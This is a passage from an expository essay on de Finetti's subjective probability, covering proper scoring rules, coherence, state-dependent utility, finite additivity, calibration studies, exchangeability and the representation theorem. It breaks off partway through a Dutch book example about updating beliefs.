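De Finetti became dissatisfied with bets because, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that a person might choose a price based partly on what the opponent believes. Suppose the maker believes after the test that the batch is bad with probability 0.30, and he knows that the buyer believes 0.79. If the maker quotes 0.60, the buyer will buy tickets that the maker thinks are worth 0.30. The maker expects to gain 0.30 on each ticket, whereas he would expect to gain nothing at his honest price. De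 Finetti gave this as his reason for abandoning bets in his two-page note *The Role of 'Dutch Books' and of 'Proper Scoring Rules'* (1981), where he wrote that betting "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games".

His alternative was a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a stated probability once the outcome is known. The person states a number x for an event. He pays a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. Statisticians call this the Brier score. If the person's actual probability is p, the penalty he expects is

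p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, the probability the maker states, and (x − p)² is smallest when x = p. So he does best to state what he believes, and he has no opponent to outguess. If he believes the probability is 0.30, he expects a penalty of 0.21 if he states 0.30 and a penalty of 0.30 if he states 0.60.

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to do better than by stating their true probability, and strictly proper if they should expect every other statement to do worse. The quadratic rule, which penalizes the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is strictly proper, but few formulas are. If the penalty were the distance itself, a stated probability x would be penalized 1 − x when the event happened and x when it didn't, and someone who believed 0.30 would do best to say 0. If the penalty were the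 cube of the distance, someone who believed 0.80 would do best to say 0.67.

The quadratic penalty also exposes incoherence, as we can see by comparing the earlier person, who states 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, with someone who states 0.6 and 0.4.

| Stated for rain and no rain | Total penalty if it rains | Total penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
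| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The pair (0.6, 0.4) has a total penalty 0.02 lower than (0.7, 0.5), whether or not it rains. De Finetti explained this with geometry. Each pair of statements is a point on a graph, with the number for rain on the horizontal axis and the number for no rain on the vertical axis. Rain corresponds to the corner (1, 0) and dry weather to the corner (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between these corners. The total penalty is the squared distance from the stated point to the corner for the actual weather. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner by the square of the step, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

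The same construction works for any finite number of events. The possible outcomes are the corners of a solid figure, and the coherent statements fill it. For any set of statements outside the figure, the nearest point in the figure is closer to every corner, so it has a smaller penalty in every outcome. Conversely, a coherent set of statements has the smallest expected penalty by the person's own probabilities. No other set can have a smaller penalty in every outcome, because its expected penalty would then be smaller too. De Finetti thus proved that a person's statements allow a Dutch book exactly when some other set of statements would incur a smaller total penalty whatever happens.

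This theorem gives the person with 0.7 and 0.5 a reason to change his numbers, but not to adopt any particular belief. Any number for rain from about 0.59 to 0.61, with its complement for no rain, also beats his pair whether or not it rains. He may decide on reflection that he believes 0.7 and 0.3, which does much better than his original pair if it rains and worse if it does not.

Later mathematicians asked how much the result depends on squaring. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that it holds for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up penalties over a finite set of possibilities, as Pruss (2021) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*. Schervish and colleagues extended it to conditional forecasts. They also found that if the penalty jumps at some point, an incoherent forecaster may have no coherent rival with a lower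 penalty in every outcome. Under mild conditions, a rival who picks his forecast at random will still have a lower expected penalty in every outcome.

The theorem depends on the rule being proper, and critics object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Under a proper rule, people whose beliefs already obey the laws of probability minimize their expected penalty by reporting those beliefs honestly. But someone who gives weights of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and uses these weights to work out his expected penalty, minimizes it by misreporting them as about 0.58 and 0.42. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to prove from the penalty alone that beliefs must be probabilities. It is less serious for de Finetti, who had the betting argument for coherence and wanted the penalty mainly as a better way to measure beliefs.

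### Small stakes and Savage's preferences

Prices and penalties are both in money, and the value of an extra pound depends on how much a person already has. Take someone with 500 pounds of savings who thinks each doubling of his wealth is equally good, and who gives rain a probability of 1/2. He should pay at most 191 pounds for a ticket that pays 500 pounds if it rains, and he should not sell such a ticket for less than 309 pounds. These prices imply a probability of 0.38 when he buys and 0.62 when he sells. If the ticket pays only 5 pounds, his highest buying price is 2.49 pounds, which implies a probability of 0.499. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small, so that money would be worth nearly the same to the person whether he won or lost.

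Ramsey distrusted small bets because people's "reluctance to bother about trifles" affects the measurement. Gillies answers that there should be a size of bet small enough not to hurt a person and large enough to make him think, especially if he is cooperating with the measurement.

De Finetti also had a reason to keep probability separate from utility. Two people with very different fortunes can agree about the chance of rain, and a manufacturer can work out how likely a batch is to be bad before considering what a bad batch would cost. In 1957 de Finetti still hesitated to follow Savage in combining the two. By 1964 he accepted that a formulation based on expected utility might be better, and in his 1970 treatise he used decision theory to introduce probability, though he was somewhat sceptical about utility. Gillies prefers de Finetti's earlier position because he sees no sensible way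 to measure the value of an hour's swimming against that of an hour's reading.

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences between acts, without assuming probability or utility. An act specifies the consequence in each possible state of the world. Savage laid down postulates that the preferences should satisfy. The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings contain no cycles. States in which two acts have the same consequences do not affect the choice between them. Suppose two insurance contracts both pay the maker 2,000 dollars if the batch is good, and he prefers the first because of what it pays if the batch is bad. He should still prefer it if both contracts paid nothing for a good batch.

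We can work out a person's probability from such preferences without asking him to quote a price. For example, the maker could choose between winning 100 dollars if the batch is bad and winning 100 dollars if five tosses of a fair coin give one of a chosen set of sequences. He regards the 32 possible sequences of heads and tails as equally likely. If he prefers to bet on the batch when the set has 9 sequences, and on the coin when it has 10, then his probability that the batch is bad lies between 9/32 and 10/32, or 0.28 and 0.31. More tosses narrow the interval. His feelings about large and small sums no longer matter, because both bets have the same prize.

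Once a person's probabilities are known, they can be used to measure utility. The best consequence is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Another consequence has a utility of 0.8 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and having a 0.8 chance of the best consequence and a 0.2 chance of the worst. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event and a utility scale that is fixed once its zero and unit are chosen.

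### The same choices from different beliefs

Savage's method works only if 100 dollars is worth as much to the maker whether the batch is good or bad. The same assumption is needed when an everyday decision seems to reveal a probability. Suppose an engineer would pay up to 2,000 pounds to remove a possible fault that would cost his firm 100,000. This implies that he gives the fault a probability of 0.02. But if losing 100,000 would nearly ruin the firm, he would pay more than 2,000 for the same degree of belief, because each pound saved is worth more to him if the fault is there.

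Small stakes do not fix this. Suppose the maker will have 20,000 dollars if the batch is good and 10,000 if it is bad, and that a dollar is worth twice as much to him when he has half as much money. He believes the batch is bad with probability 0.30. If he buys a one-dollar ticket on "bad" at price x, he gains 2(1 − x) units of value if the batch is bad and loses x units if it is good. He finds the ticket fair when 0.30 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0.70 × x, which gives x = 0.46. Anyone who reads his price as his probability overestimates it by more than half, and the error is the same for a one-cent ticket. The quadratic penalty, paid in small sums, would also lead him to state 0.46.

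Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler published this objection in 1988 in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) reprinted. Kadane and Winkler argued that the payoffs of the bet or penalty are only part of the trouble, because the person may have other stakes in the event. This makes the measurement least reliable for the people whose opinions we would most like to have, such as the maker judging his own lamps or a surgeon judging her own operation.

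The general difficulty is that choices depend only on the product of probability and value. Suppose one person gives a state of the world a probability of 1/2 and values a dollar equally whether or not that state occurs. Another gives it a probability of 2/3 but values a dollar half as much if it occurs. For the first person, a dollar counts for 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 in either case. For the second, it counts for 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 if the state occurs and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if it does not. Both treat the two dollars as equally good, so they will make the same choice between any two gambles for money. Their choices will still agree after they see new data, which multiply both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio.

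The American statistician Herman Rubin reached this conclusion from axioms in 1987. He started from weaker assumptions about rational choice than Savage's and found that they determine the product of the prior and the utility, but not each separately.

In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used two currencies to show that even Savage's full set of postulates does not by itself determine a person's probabilities. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either one euro or two, and someone values a ticket paying one dollar at $0.50 whichever of the two rates it is a bet on. He is then equally happy with one euro if the first rate comes about or two euros if the second does, so his prices for tickets paying one euro must be 2/3 and 1/3 of a euro. His preferences are coherent in both currencies, and Savage's theorem gives the first rate a unique probability in each, but it is 1/2 in dollars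 and 2/3 in euros. The probability is unique only once we decide which prize has the same value in every state. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2011) examines how the currency in which a loss is paid affects the ranking of statistical decisions.

One reply is to choose people and prizes carefully. If a person has no other stake in the event and values the prize equally either way, his price reveals his belief. A disinterested colleague can therefore give a usable probability for the maker's batch. It also helps to pay the penalty in lottery tickets instead of money, so that a better score means a higher chance of one fixed prize. This removes the effect of valuing large and small sums unevenly, but not the effect of wanting the prize more in one state than another. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective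 Probabilities*, report that theorists insist on strong extra assumptions of this kind, or on corrections to what people state. But choices alone cannot show that a prize has the same value in every state.

In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed another solution: asking the person about imaginary gambles in which a device with known chances decides both the prize and the state of the world. The maker might imagine that a coin toss makes his batch good or bad, and say whether he would rather have a dollar after heads or after tails. His answer would show how he values money in each state, and dividing this out of his real choices would leave his probability. The method works in principle, but it gives up what attracted de Finetti to bets, which is that they measure belief by what a person does. No bookmaker can offer the maker this gamble, so he can only say what he would choose.

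Someone who acts alone can largely ignore the problem. If the maker uses 0.46 and treats all dollars as equal, he will make the same small decisions as if he used 0.30 and gave extra weight to dollars in the bad state. But a buyer who hears 0.46 may take it for the maker's opinion about the lamps, when it also reflects the maker's bank balance. Berkovitz reads de Finetti as holding that bets only measure a belief the maker already has. On that reading the maker's belief can still be 0.30, but de Finetti moves some way back towards introspection, which he and Ramsey had hoped to do without.

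### A lottery over all the whole numbers

The Dutch book argument gives the addition rule for any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Most mathematicians also assume countable additivity, which extends the rule to an infinite list of such events. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician whose 1933 axioms became standard, required it but admitted that he chose it for its usefulness, since nobody can observe infinitely many events. De Finetti accepted only finite additivity, and in 1974 he called the stronger rule an "unjustified and even untenable assumption".

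His main example was a lottery in which somebody picks a whole number and every number is equally likely. If each number has the same probability above zero, enough of them will add up to more than 1, so each must have probability zero. Countable additivity then makes the total 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although some number is certain to come up. The rule therefore makes the lottery impossible, and anyone who assigns probabilities to an unknown whole number must put at least 99% on some finite set of numbers. De Finetti saw no reason why logic should forbid a person to consider all whole numbers equally likely. With finite additivity, every number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1.

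In 1933 he had found the same pattern in arithmetic. If you subtract from a whole number the largest square that does not exceed it, you get a remainder. For 27 the remainder is 2, because the largest square up to 27 is 25. Among the first million numbers only 1,000 have remainder 0, and their share shrinks towards zero as the list grows. Every other remainder also has a limiting frequency of zero, even though every number has some remainder.

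Finite additivity has its own problem. Someone who gives every number in an infinite lottery a probability of zero regards it as fair to give away a ticket on each number that pays one dollar if the number wins. If he gives away all the tickets, he is certain to lose a dollar. De Finetti knew this, and he avoided it by defining coherence so that an opponent may combine only finitely many bets. Gillies finds this awkward because de Finetti argued that people bet on only finitely many events, which is a reason to ignore infinite lotteries, but also complained that the standard rule does not let him give every number in one the same probability.

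The philosopher Jon Williamson argued in 1999 that bets on infinitely many events can make sense. In his example, a sealed parcel in the next room contains a computer printout of a whole number, and someone must quote a price for a bet on each possible number. A computer could print only numbers up to some limit, but that limit is so hard to determine that it is easier to give an endless list of prices. If people can bet on the whole list, and only a finite amount of money may change hands, the usual Dutch book argument proves countable additivity. The example also counts against spreading probability evenly over all the numbers, since anyone would think a shorter number more likely than one with a billion digits. Gillies takes Williamson's argument as proof that de Finetti was wrong. The argument shows that many people facing such a parcel would have countably additive prices, but it requires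 everyone to have them only if a person who accepts each bet singly must also accept infinitely many together.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, proved that, under certain conditions, no rival forecasts have a lower total penalty than a finitely additive person's forecasts in every outcome, even when there are infinitely many penalties. In the lottery, someone who states zero for every number gets a total penalty of exactly 1, from the number that comes up. Suppose a rival states q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and the squares of these numbers add up to T. If number n comes up, the rival's penalty is 1 − 2qₙ + T. For this to be less than 1 in every case, every qₙ must be larger than T/2. But then infinitely many of the squares would exceed the same positive amount, and T could not be finite. So although an endless list of bets would ruin the person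 who states zero, an endless list of penalties does not let a rival do better in every outcome. This is another reason to prefer penalties, as de Finetti did, though he did not know of it.

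## How well people's stated probabilities have performed

De Finetti tried out his quadratic penalty by asking people for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a defeat in upcoming football matches, then scoring them once the results were in. In 1962 he published a paper on whether it makes sense to speak of good probability appraisers. He still held that no fact can prove a belief wrong, but he wrote that comparing probabilities with events "may be an element influencing my further judgment" (quoted in Dawid 2018, *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*).

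A single match is weak evidence of who forecasts well. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) scores several forecasts of a match that Brazil won. One person gave Brazil 50% and each of the other two results 25%. Another gave Brazil 55%, one of the other results 45%, and the third 0%. Half the sum of the squared errors is 0.19 for the first person and 0.20 for the second, so the second scores worse despite giving Brazil a higher probability. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so it ranks the second person higher.

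Robert Winkler ran similar experiments around 1971 with American football games. He then worked with the meteorologist Allan Murphy on weather forecasters, who state probabilities every working day.

### What calibration measures

A person is calibrated if 80% of the statements they give a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true, 30% of those they give 0.3, and so on. If only 70% of the first group are true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are, the person is underconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed what psychologists and meteorologists had found by then.

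A person can be calibrated without knowing much. Suppose 100 of the maker's next thousand batches are bad, and he gives every batch a 0.10 probability of being bad. He is perfectly calibrated, and his average penalty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Suppose instead that he tests 25 lamps from each batch and states his posterior probability, which is 0.02 after no failures, 0.30 after three and 0.75 after five. If his figures for good and bad batches are right, he will still be calibrated in the long run, but his average penalty will fall to about 0.073.

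Murphy showed in 1973 that the average penalty always equals the variability of the events themselves, plus any miscalibration, minus what he called resolution, the forecaster's success in sorting events into groups that really do have different frequencies. Here the variability is 0.09 and the resolution is 0.017. Calibration is therefore good evidence of skill when a person's probabilities are spread out, because the maker has to know something about individual batches to be right at both 0.02 and 0.75.

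### Weather forecasters

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 forecasts that he had graded by how sure he was. Of those he graded "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those in his middle grade and 78.7% of those he called doubtful.

The American weather service began publishing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. Lichtenstein and colleagues give its results for April 1967 to March 1968, in curves that are each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the period just after the forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.03 on average. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was still only 0.05, partly because the forecasters used high probabilities less often at that range.

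Some groups did worse. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts for a 1951 study and mostly put the probability of rain too high. So did forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle, in 7,188 forecasts that Murphy and Winkler collected. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. If so, their stated probabilities reflected their stake in the event as well as their beliefs.

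Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked four forecasters in Denver about the next high or low temperature. The forecasters averaged 26 years of experience in forecasting and nearly six in stating probabilities. Two named ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the temperature, and the ranges contained it about that often. The other two had to use ranges 5 or 9 degrees wide and say how probable each was, and their probabilities were much too high. With two people in each group, the difference could be due to the individuals rather than the type of question. But it suggests that long experience makes forecasters' probabilities accurate only for some kinds of question.

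### Overconfidence in the laboratory

People without such practice are usually overconfident. In a 1962 study, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 200 personality profiles of hospital patients to 28 psychology students, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists. The participants judged whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons and stated the probability that they were right. The students were right 70% of the time but stated an average probability of 0.78. All three groups were overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time and stated an average probability of only 0.83.

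People did worse when they gave numerical ranges. Across the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people named ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. If the planners of a clinical trial ask doctors for a range within which a drug's effect will lie, the doctors' ranges may well be too narrow.

Feedback helps people state better-calibrated probabilities. In a 1958 experiment, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and gave a probability that each answer was right. Of 14 people who saw their calibration after each of five sessions, 13 improved, and the average gap between their stated probabilities and how often they were right shrank by 48%. Among six people who got no such feedback, the gap grew by 36%. Training also worked in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff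 (1980), but the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the people seemed to need no training in some tasks.

### Whether a coherent person must be calibrated

Coherence does not guarantee any of this, since even de Finetti's numerologist was coherent. But there is a theorem about what coherent people must expect of themselves.

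*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) presents a theorem about a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. If he is coherent, he must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. He must be equally certain of being calibrated on any selection of days, such as all days that follow rain, if he selects each day before knowing its outcome.

Without feedback, a coherent person may not expect to be calibrated. Suppose the maker is about to ship 100 batches made with the same new filament, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will ruin them all. He gives each batch a 0.10 probability of being bad, but he expects either none or all of them to be bad, rather than ten. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, note that someone who gets no feedback expects calibration on an exchangeable set of events only if he thinks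 the events are independent. Many laboratory subjects were not told the answers during the experiment, so their poor calibration does not prove that they were incoherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the findings of overconfidence were probably sound.

Dawid considered his theorem destructive. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks has an even chance of being exceeded, and over many years the actual temperature is higher on 80% of days. Any sensible person would start naming higher temperatures. But the coherent forecaster has already ruled out being miscalibrated, so he has to attribute the record to bad luck. Dawid concluded that people should treat their probabilities as they would a statistical model, and change them when they perform badly, even though this is incoherent.

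Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. He also pointed out that the theorem requires the forecaster to have decided in advance how he would respond to every possible future observation and discovery, which nobody can do. This defends the theorem but makes coherence over a lifetime an ideal that no real forecaster reaches. On this view, a forecaster who changes his probabilities after a bad run is only revising opinions that were never complete.

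Correcting a forecaster's probabilities can make them inconsistent. Suppose someone finds that events the forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 happen 30% of the time, and decides to read every 0.2 as 0.3. If the forecaster then gives 0.2 to each of five results, exactly one of which must occur, the corrected probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on all corrections of this kind.

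### Whether payment draws out honest answers

Under a proper scoring rule, people do best by reporting their true probabilities, but they still have to understand this and care. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the version that rewards people with chances of winning a fixed prize, which had become economists' preferred method.

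The subjects were undergraduates in Pittsburgh, about 60 in each version of the experiment. A computer chose a red or a blue urn and told the students the probability of red, for example 0.8, which they only had to report back. A student who reported q won 8 dollars with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. So when red had probability 0.8, an honest report gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue, or 84% overall.

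| What the students knew about the payment | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty gave the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Students who saw the chances gave false reports nearly twice as often as those who did not, and their errors leaned towards 0.5. In another version, students learned the chances only gradually, from the results of each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% in the last two of ten rounds.

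Under the quadratic rule, a small misreport only slightly reduces the chance of winning. Reporting 0.7 instead of an honest 0.8 lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, while raising the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some students wrote afterwards that they liked reporting 0.5 because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn it was.

The experiment measures only whether people report a number they have just read, so it does not show how well they form beliefs. But misreporting can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment in which men entered competitions more often than women, partly because they were more confident. When participants saw the incentives in detail, the difference between men's and women's stated confidence disappeared. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation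 and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed that reported probabilities were pulled towards the centre. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the subject more widely in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

Theorists have found other ways a proper rule can go wrong. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, ask when an experimenter can pay people to report a belief honestly without distorting the choice they make alongside it. Suppose a student thinks two of three answers are equally likely to be correct and knows that the third is wrong. She gets a prize for a correct answer, and a bonus, reduced by a quadratic penalty, for accurately stating the probability that her answer is correct. If the maximum bonus is more than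 twice the prize, she does best to choose the answer she knows is wrong and state a probability of 0.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) deals with forecasters who must first do costly research. The maker who tests 25 lamps per batch lowers his expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.073. If the largest possible penalty is 100 dollars, the test is worth about 1.70 dollars to him, so he will probably skip it and state 0.10, his honest estimate without the test.

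### A standard for reasoning

Ordinary judgements also break the rules of probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active young woman called Linda to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

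Such findings did not trouble de Finetti or Lindley. In a passage that de Finetti quoted with approval in 1974, Lindley wrote that evidence of incoherence shows that the statistician has something new to tell people. "Our method is not empirical", he added. People's failure to follow the theory is therefore no reason to reject it, just as their mistakes in long division are no reason to reject the rules of arithmetic.

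The comparison with arithmetic is a weaker answer to someone who wants to use the program, because arithmetic works on numbers that somebody has already counted, whereas de Finetti's rules need numbers that a person has to produce. If a doctor's probabilities are too high, making them coherent with each other will not correct that. De Finetti also claimed that penalties reveal what a person believes. This is a claim about behaviour, so experiments like the one in Pittsburgh can count against it.

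De Finetti suggested that people who find it hard to name a probability could infer it from what they would pay to remove a risk, or work backwards from imagined data, a method he credited to Savage and the British statistician I. J. Good. The maker, for example, could ask himself how many failures among 25 lamps would leave him undecided between a good and a bad batch. If his answer is four, a result about 10 times as likely with a bad batch as with a good one, his prior probability of a bad batch must be about 1/11, or 0.09, close to the 0.10 he announced.

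De Finetti also accepted a range, such as 20% to 30%. The effect of a rough answer depends on the data that follow. If the maker can say only that his prior lies between 0.05 and 0.20, his posterior after three failures lies between 0.17 and 0.49.

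## Learning from data without an unknown true probability

Statisticians usually explain learning from coin tosses by supposing that the coin has a constant but unknown probability of landing heads, that the tosses are independent, and that the frequency of heads is a good estimate of that probability. De Finetti refused to speak of unknown probabilities, so he needed another account of why someone who has seen 700 heads in 1,000 tosses expects a head next time.

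### Exchangeable events

In de Finetti's sense, two events are independent for a person if learning about one would not change their probability for the other. Someone who thinks coin tosses are independent, and gives heads a probability of 1/2 each time, must therefore still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss after seeing 700 heads in 1,000.

De Finetti called the usual definition of independent events with "fixed but unknown probability" nebulous and unsatisfactory. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, quotes the complaint and replies that independence in de Finetti's sense is a fairly clear notion. That is true, but independence in this sense rules out learning, and people want to learn the unknown probability. When frequentists call coin tosses independent, they mean that the tosses would be independent for somebody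 who knew the probability, which nobody does.

De Finetti replaced the assumption of independent trials with a fixed but unknown probability by a weaker judgement, exchangeability. Events are exchangeable for a person if every order of the same results has the same probability, so that only the number of successes matters. Suppose a lamp maker gives a probability of 0.90 to a batch having 4% defective lamps and 0.10 to it having 10%. His probability that the first lamp fails and the second works is then 0.0436, the same as for the reverse order. But the lamps are not independent for him. His probability that the first lamp fails is 0.046, and if it does fail, his probability that the second fails rises to 0.053.

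Exchangeability is an opinion, and the maker may not hold it. If he knows that two machines made the lamps, he may regard the order as irrelevant within each machine's output but not across the two. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. Failures among the old machine's lamps would then make the maker expect many more from that machine but only a few more from the new one. If nobody recorded which machine made which lamp, he can go back to treating all the lamps as exchangeable. De Finetti quoted with approval the American statistician Arthur Dempster's remark that a careful observer would question exchangeability even for repeated spins of a single coin.

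### The representation theorem

De Finetti proved what a person commits himself to by judging an endless sequence of yes-or-no events exchangeable. He published the theorem in 1930 and joined it to his philosophy in *Foresight* in 1937. Such a person has exactly the same probabilities as someone who believes in an unknown constant θ, thinks the events are independent given θ, and has a prior for θ. In symbols, for any particular sequence of n events with m successes,

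P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θᵐ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dπ(θ),

where π is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Each exchangeable opinion has only one such π. The maker's π puts 0.90 on θ = 0.04 and 0.10 on θ = 0.10, so his integral is a sum of two terms. The person must also be certain that the frequency of successes will settle down to some limit, and π gives his probabilities for where that limit lies.

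One way to see why this holds is to start with N lamps that somebody judges exchangeable. If he knew that M of them fail, he would consider every arrangement of the M failures equally probable. The lamps would be like balls drawn without replacement from an urn in which M of the N balls are marked. He doesn't know M, so his opinion is a mixture of such urns, each weighted by the probability he gives to that M. If N is very large and he looks at only a few lamps, drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing with replacement, where the draws are independent and each has probability M/N of producing a marked ball. As N grows without limit, the difference vanishes and the weights on M/N become π.

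The theorem can fail for short sequences. Suppose a person draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn containing one white ball and one black. White then black and black then white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. Two whites have probability 0, which the formula gives only if π puts all its probability on θ = 0. Two blacks also have probability 0, which requires π to put all its probability on θ = 1, and no π can meet both conditions. Drawing a white ball from this urn makes another white less probable, which cannot happen under any mixture of values of θ.

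The formula is therefore exact only if the person would extend the same judgement to any number of further events. The error is small for large batches. If exactly 100 of 1,000 lamps are defective, the probability that the first two are both defective is 0.1 × 99/999 ≈ 0.0099, while the formula gives 0.0100.

De Finetti used the theorem to explain why frequentists do well in practice. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) recount in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, when a person judges events exchangeable, their probability for the next event and the observed frequency converge to the same limit. A frequentist who sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, estimates a "constant" probability of 0.70 and predicts with it will therefore be close to most people who judge the tosses exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone also warn that describing the data as coming from an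 uncertain distribution, as is usual, can suggest that a true distribution exists. The theorem requires only that the person judge the order of the events irrelevant.

De Finetti's theorem does not restrict the distribution π. A person who puts all of π on θ = 1/2 has an exchangeable opinion and never learns anything from the tosses. Hintikka noted that it is unclear which of these distributions represent rational learning from experience, so the theorem describes people who learn from frequencies without proving that anyone must.

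### A hidden urn and Pólya's urn

In his 1974 review, de Finetti used two urns to show when θ stands for something real. Somebody chooses one urn at random from 1,000,001 urns of a million balls each. One has no white balls, another has one, another two, and so on up to a million. A person then draws balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back, and may not look inside. For practical purposes, π is spread evenly from 0 to 1. After m whites in n draws, the probability that the next ball is white is

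∫₀¹ θᵐ⁺¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dθ / ∫₀¹ θᵐ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dθ = (m + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Seven whites in ten draws give 8/12, or 0.67.

The other urn, named after the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, starts with one white ball and one black. After each draw, the person returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. After n draws with m whites, the urn has n + 2 balls, of which m + 1 are white, so the probability of drawing white next is again (m + 1)/(n + 2). Whole sequences also have the same probability under both urns. In Pólya's urn, white, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white, black, white has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. For the hidden urn, the probability of either sequence is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is also 1/12.

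An observer who saw only the colours drawn could not tell the two urns apart. But the hidden urn has a real proportion of white balls that someone could count by looking inside. The contents of Pólya's urn change with every draw, so θ could only be the limit that the proportion would approach if the drawing went on forever. De Finetti called this θ "mythical". Taking it seriously would mean imagining another urn whose fixed contents already matched the limit. He thought this sillier than the picture some old demographers used to explain mortality tables, in which the Fates draw a ball for each of us every year. Pólya's urn would also need more balls than there are atoms in the world long before the proportion reached its limit.

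By the same formula, spreading π evenly gives zero probability to a law without exceptions. If all n draws so far were white, the next N are all white with probability (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 1,000 whites, this is 0.50 for another 1,000 draws, 0.001 for another million, and zero for an endless run. A person who thinks the balls might all be white has to put some probability on θ = 1 exactly. If he puts 0.01 there and spreads the rest evenly, 1,000 whites raise that probability to 0.91. Hintikka took results like these to show what a subjectivist means by betting on a generalisation, but Gillies objected that nobody could settle the bet.

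### Whether today's prices bind tomorrow's beliefs

All this learning works through conditional probabilities. To avoid a sure loss, the maker must price his conditional ticket on "bad" at 0.2955, or about 0.30, before the test. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that this price does not determine what the maker must believe after the test. Suppose three lamps fail and he announces a probability of 0.10 for a bad batch and 0.90 for a good one. These new prices are coherent, so nobody can use them alone to win from him for certain, and he no longer offers the morning's prices to combine with them.

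Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, examines the best-known attempt to close this gap, which the philosopher Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. It works against a person who announces in advance how he will respond to evidence. Suppose the maker says before the test that he will stay at 0.10 even if three lamps fail. With tickets that pay 1,000 dollars, an opponent can make these trades:

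- Before the test, the opponent sells him the conditional ticket on "bad" for 295.50 dollars.
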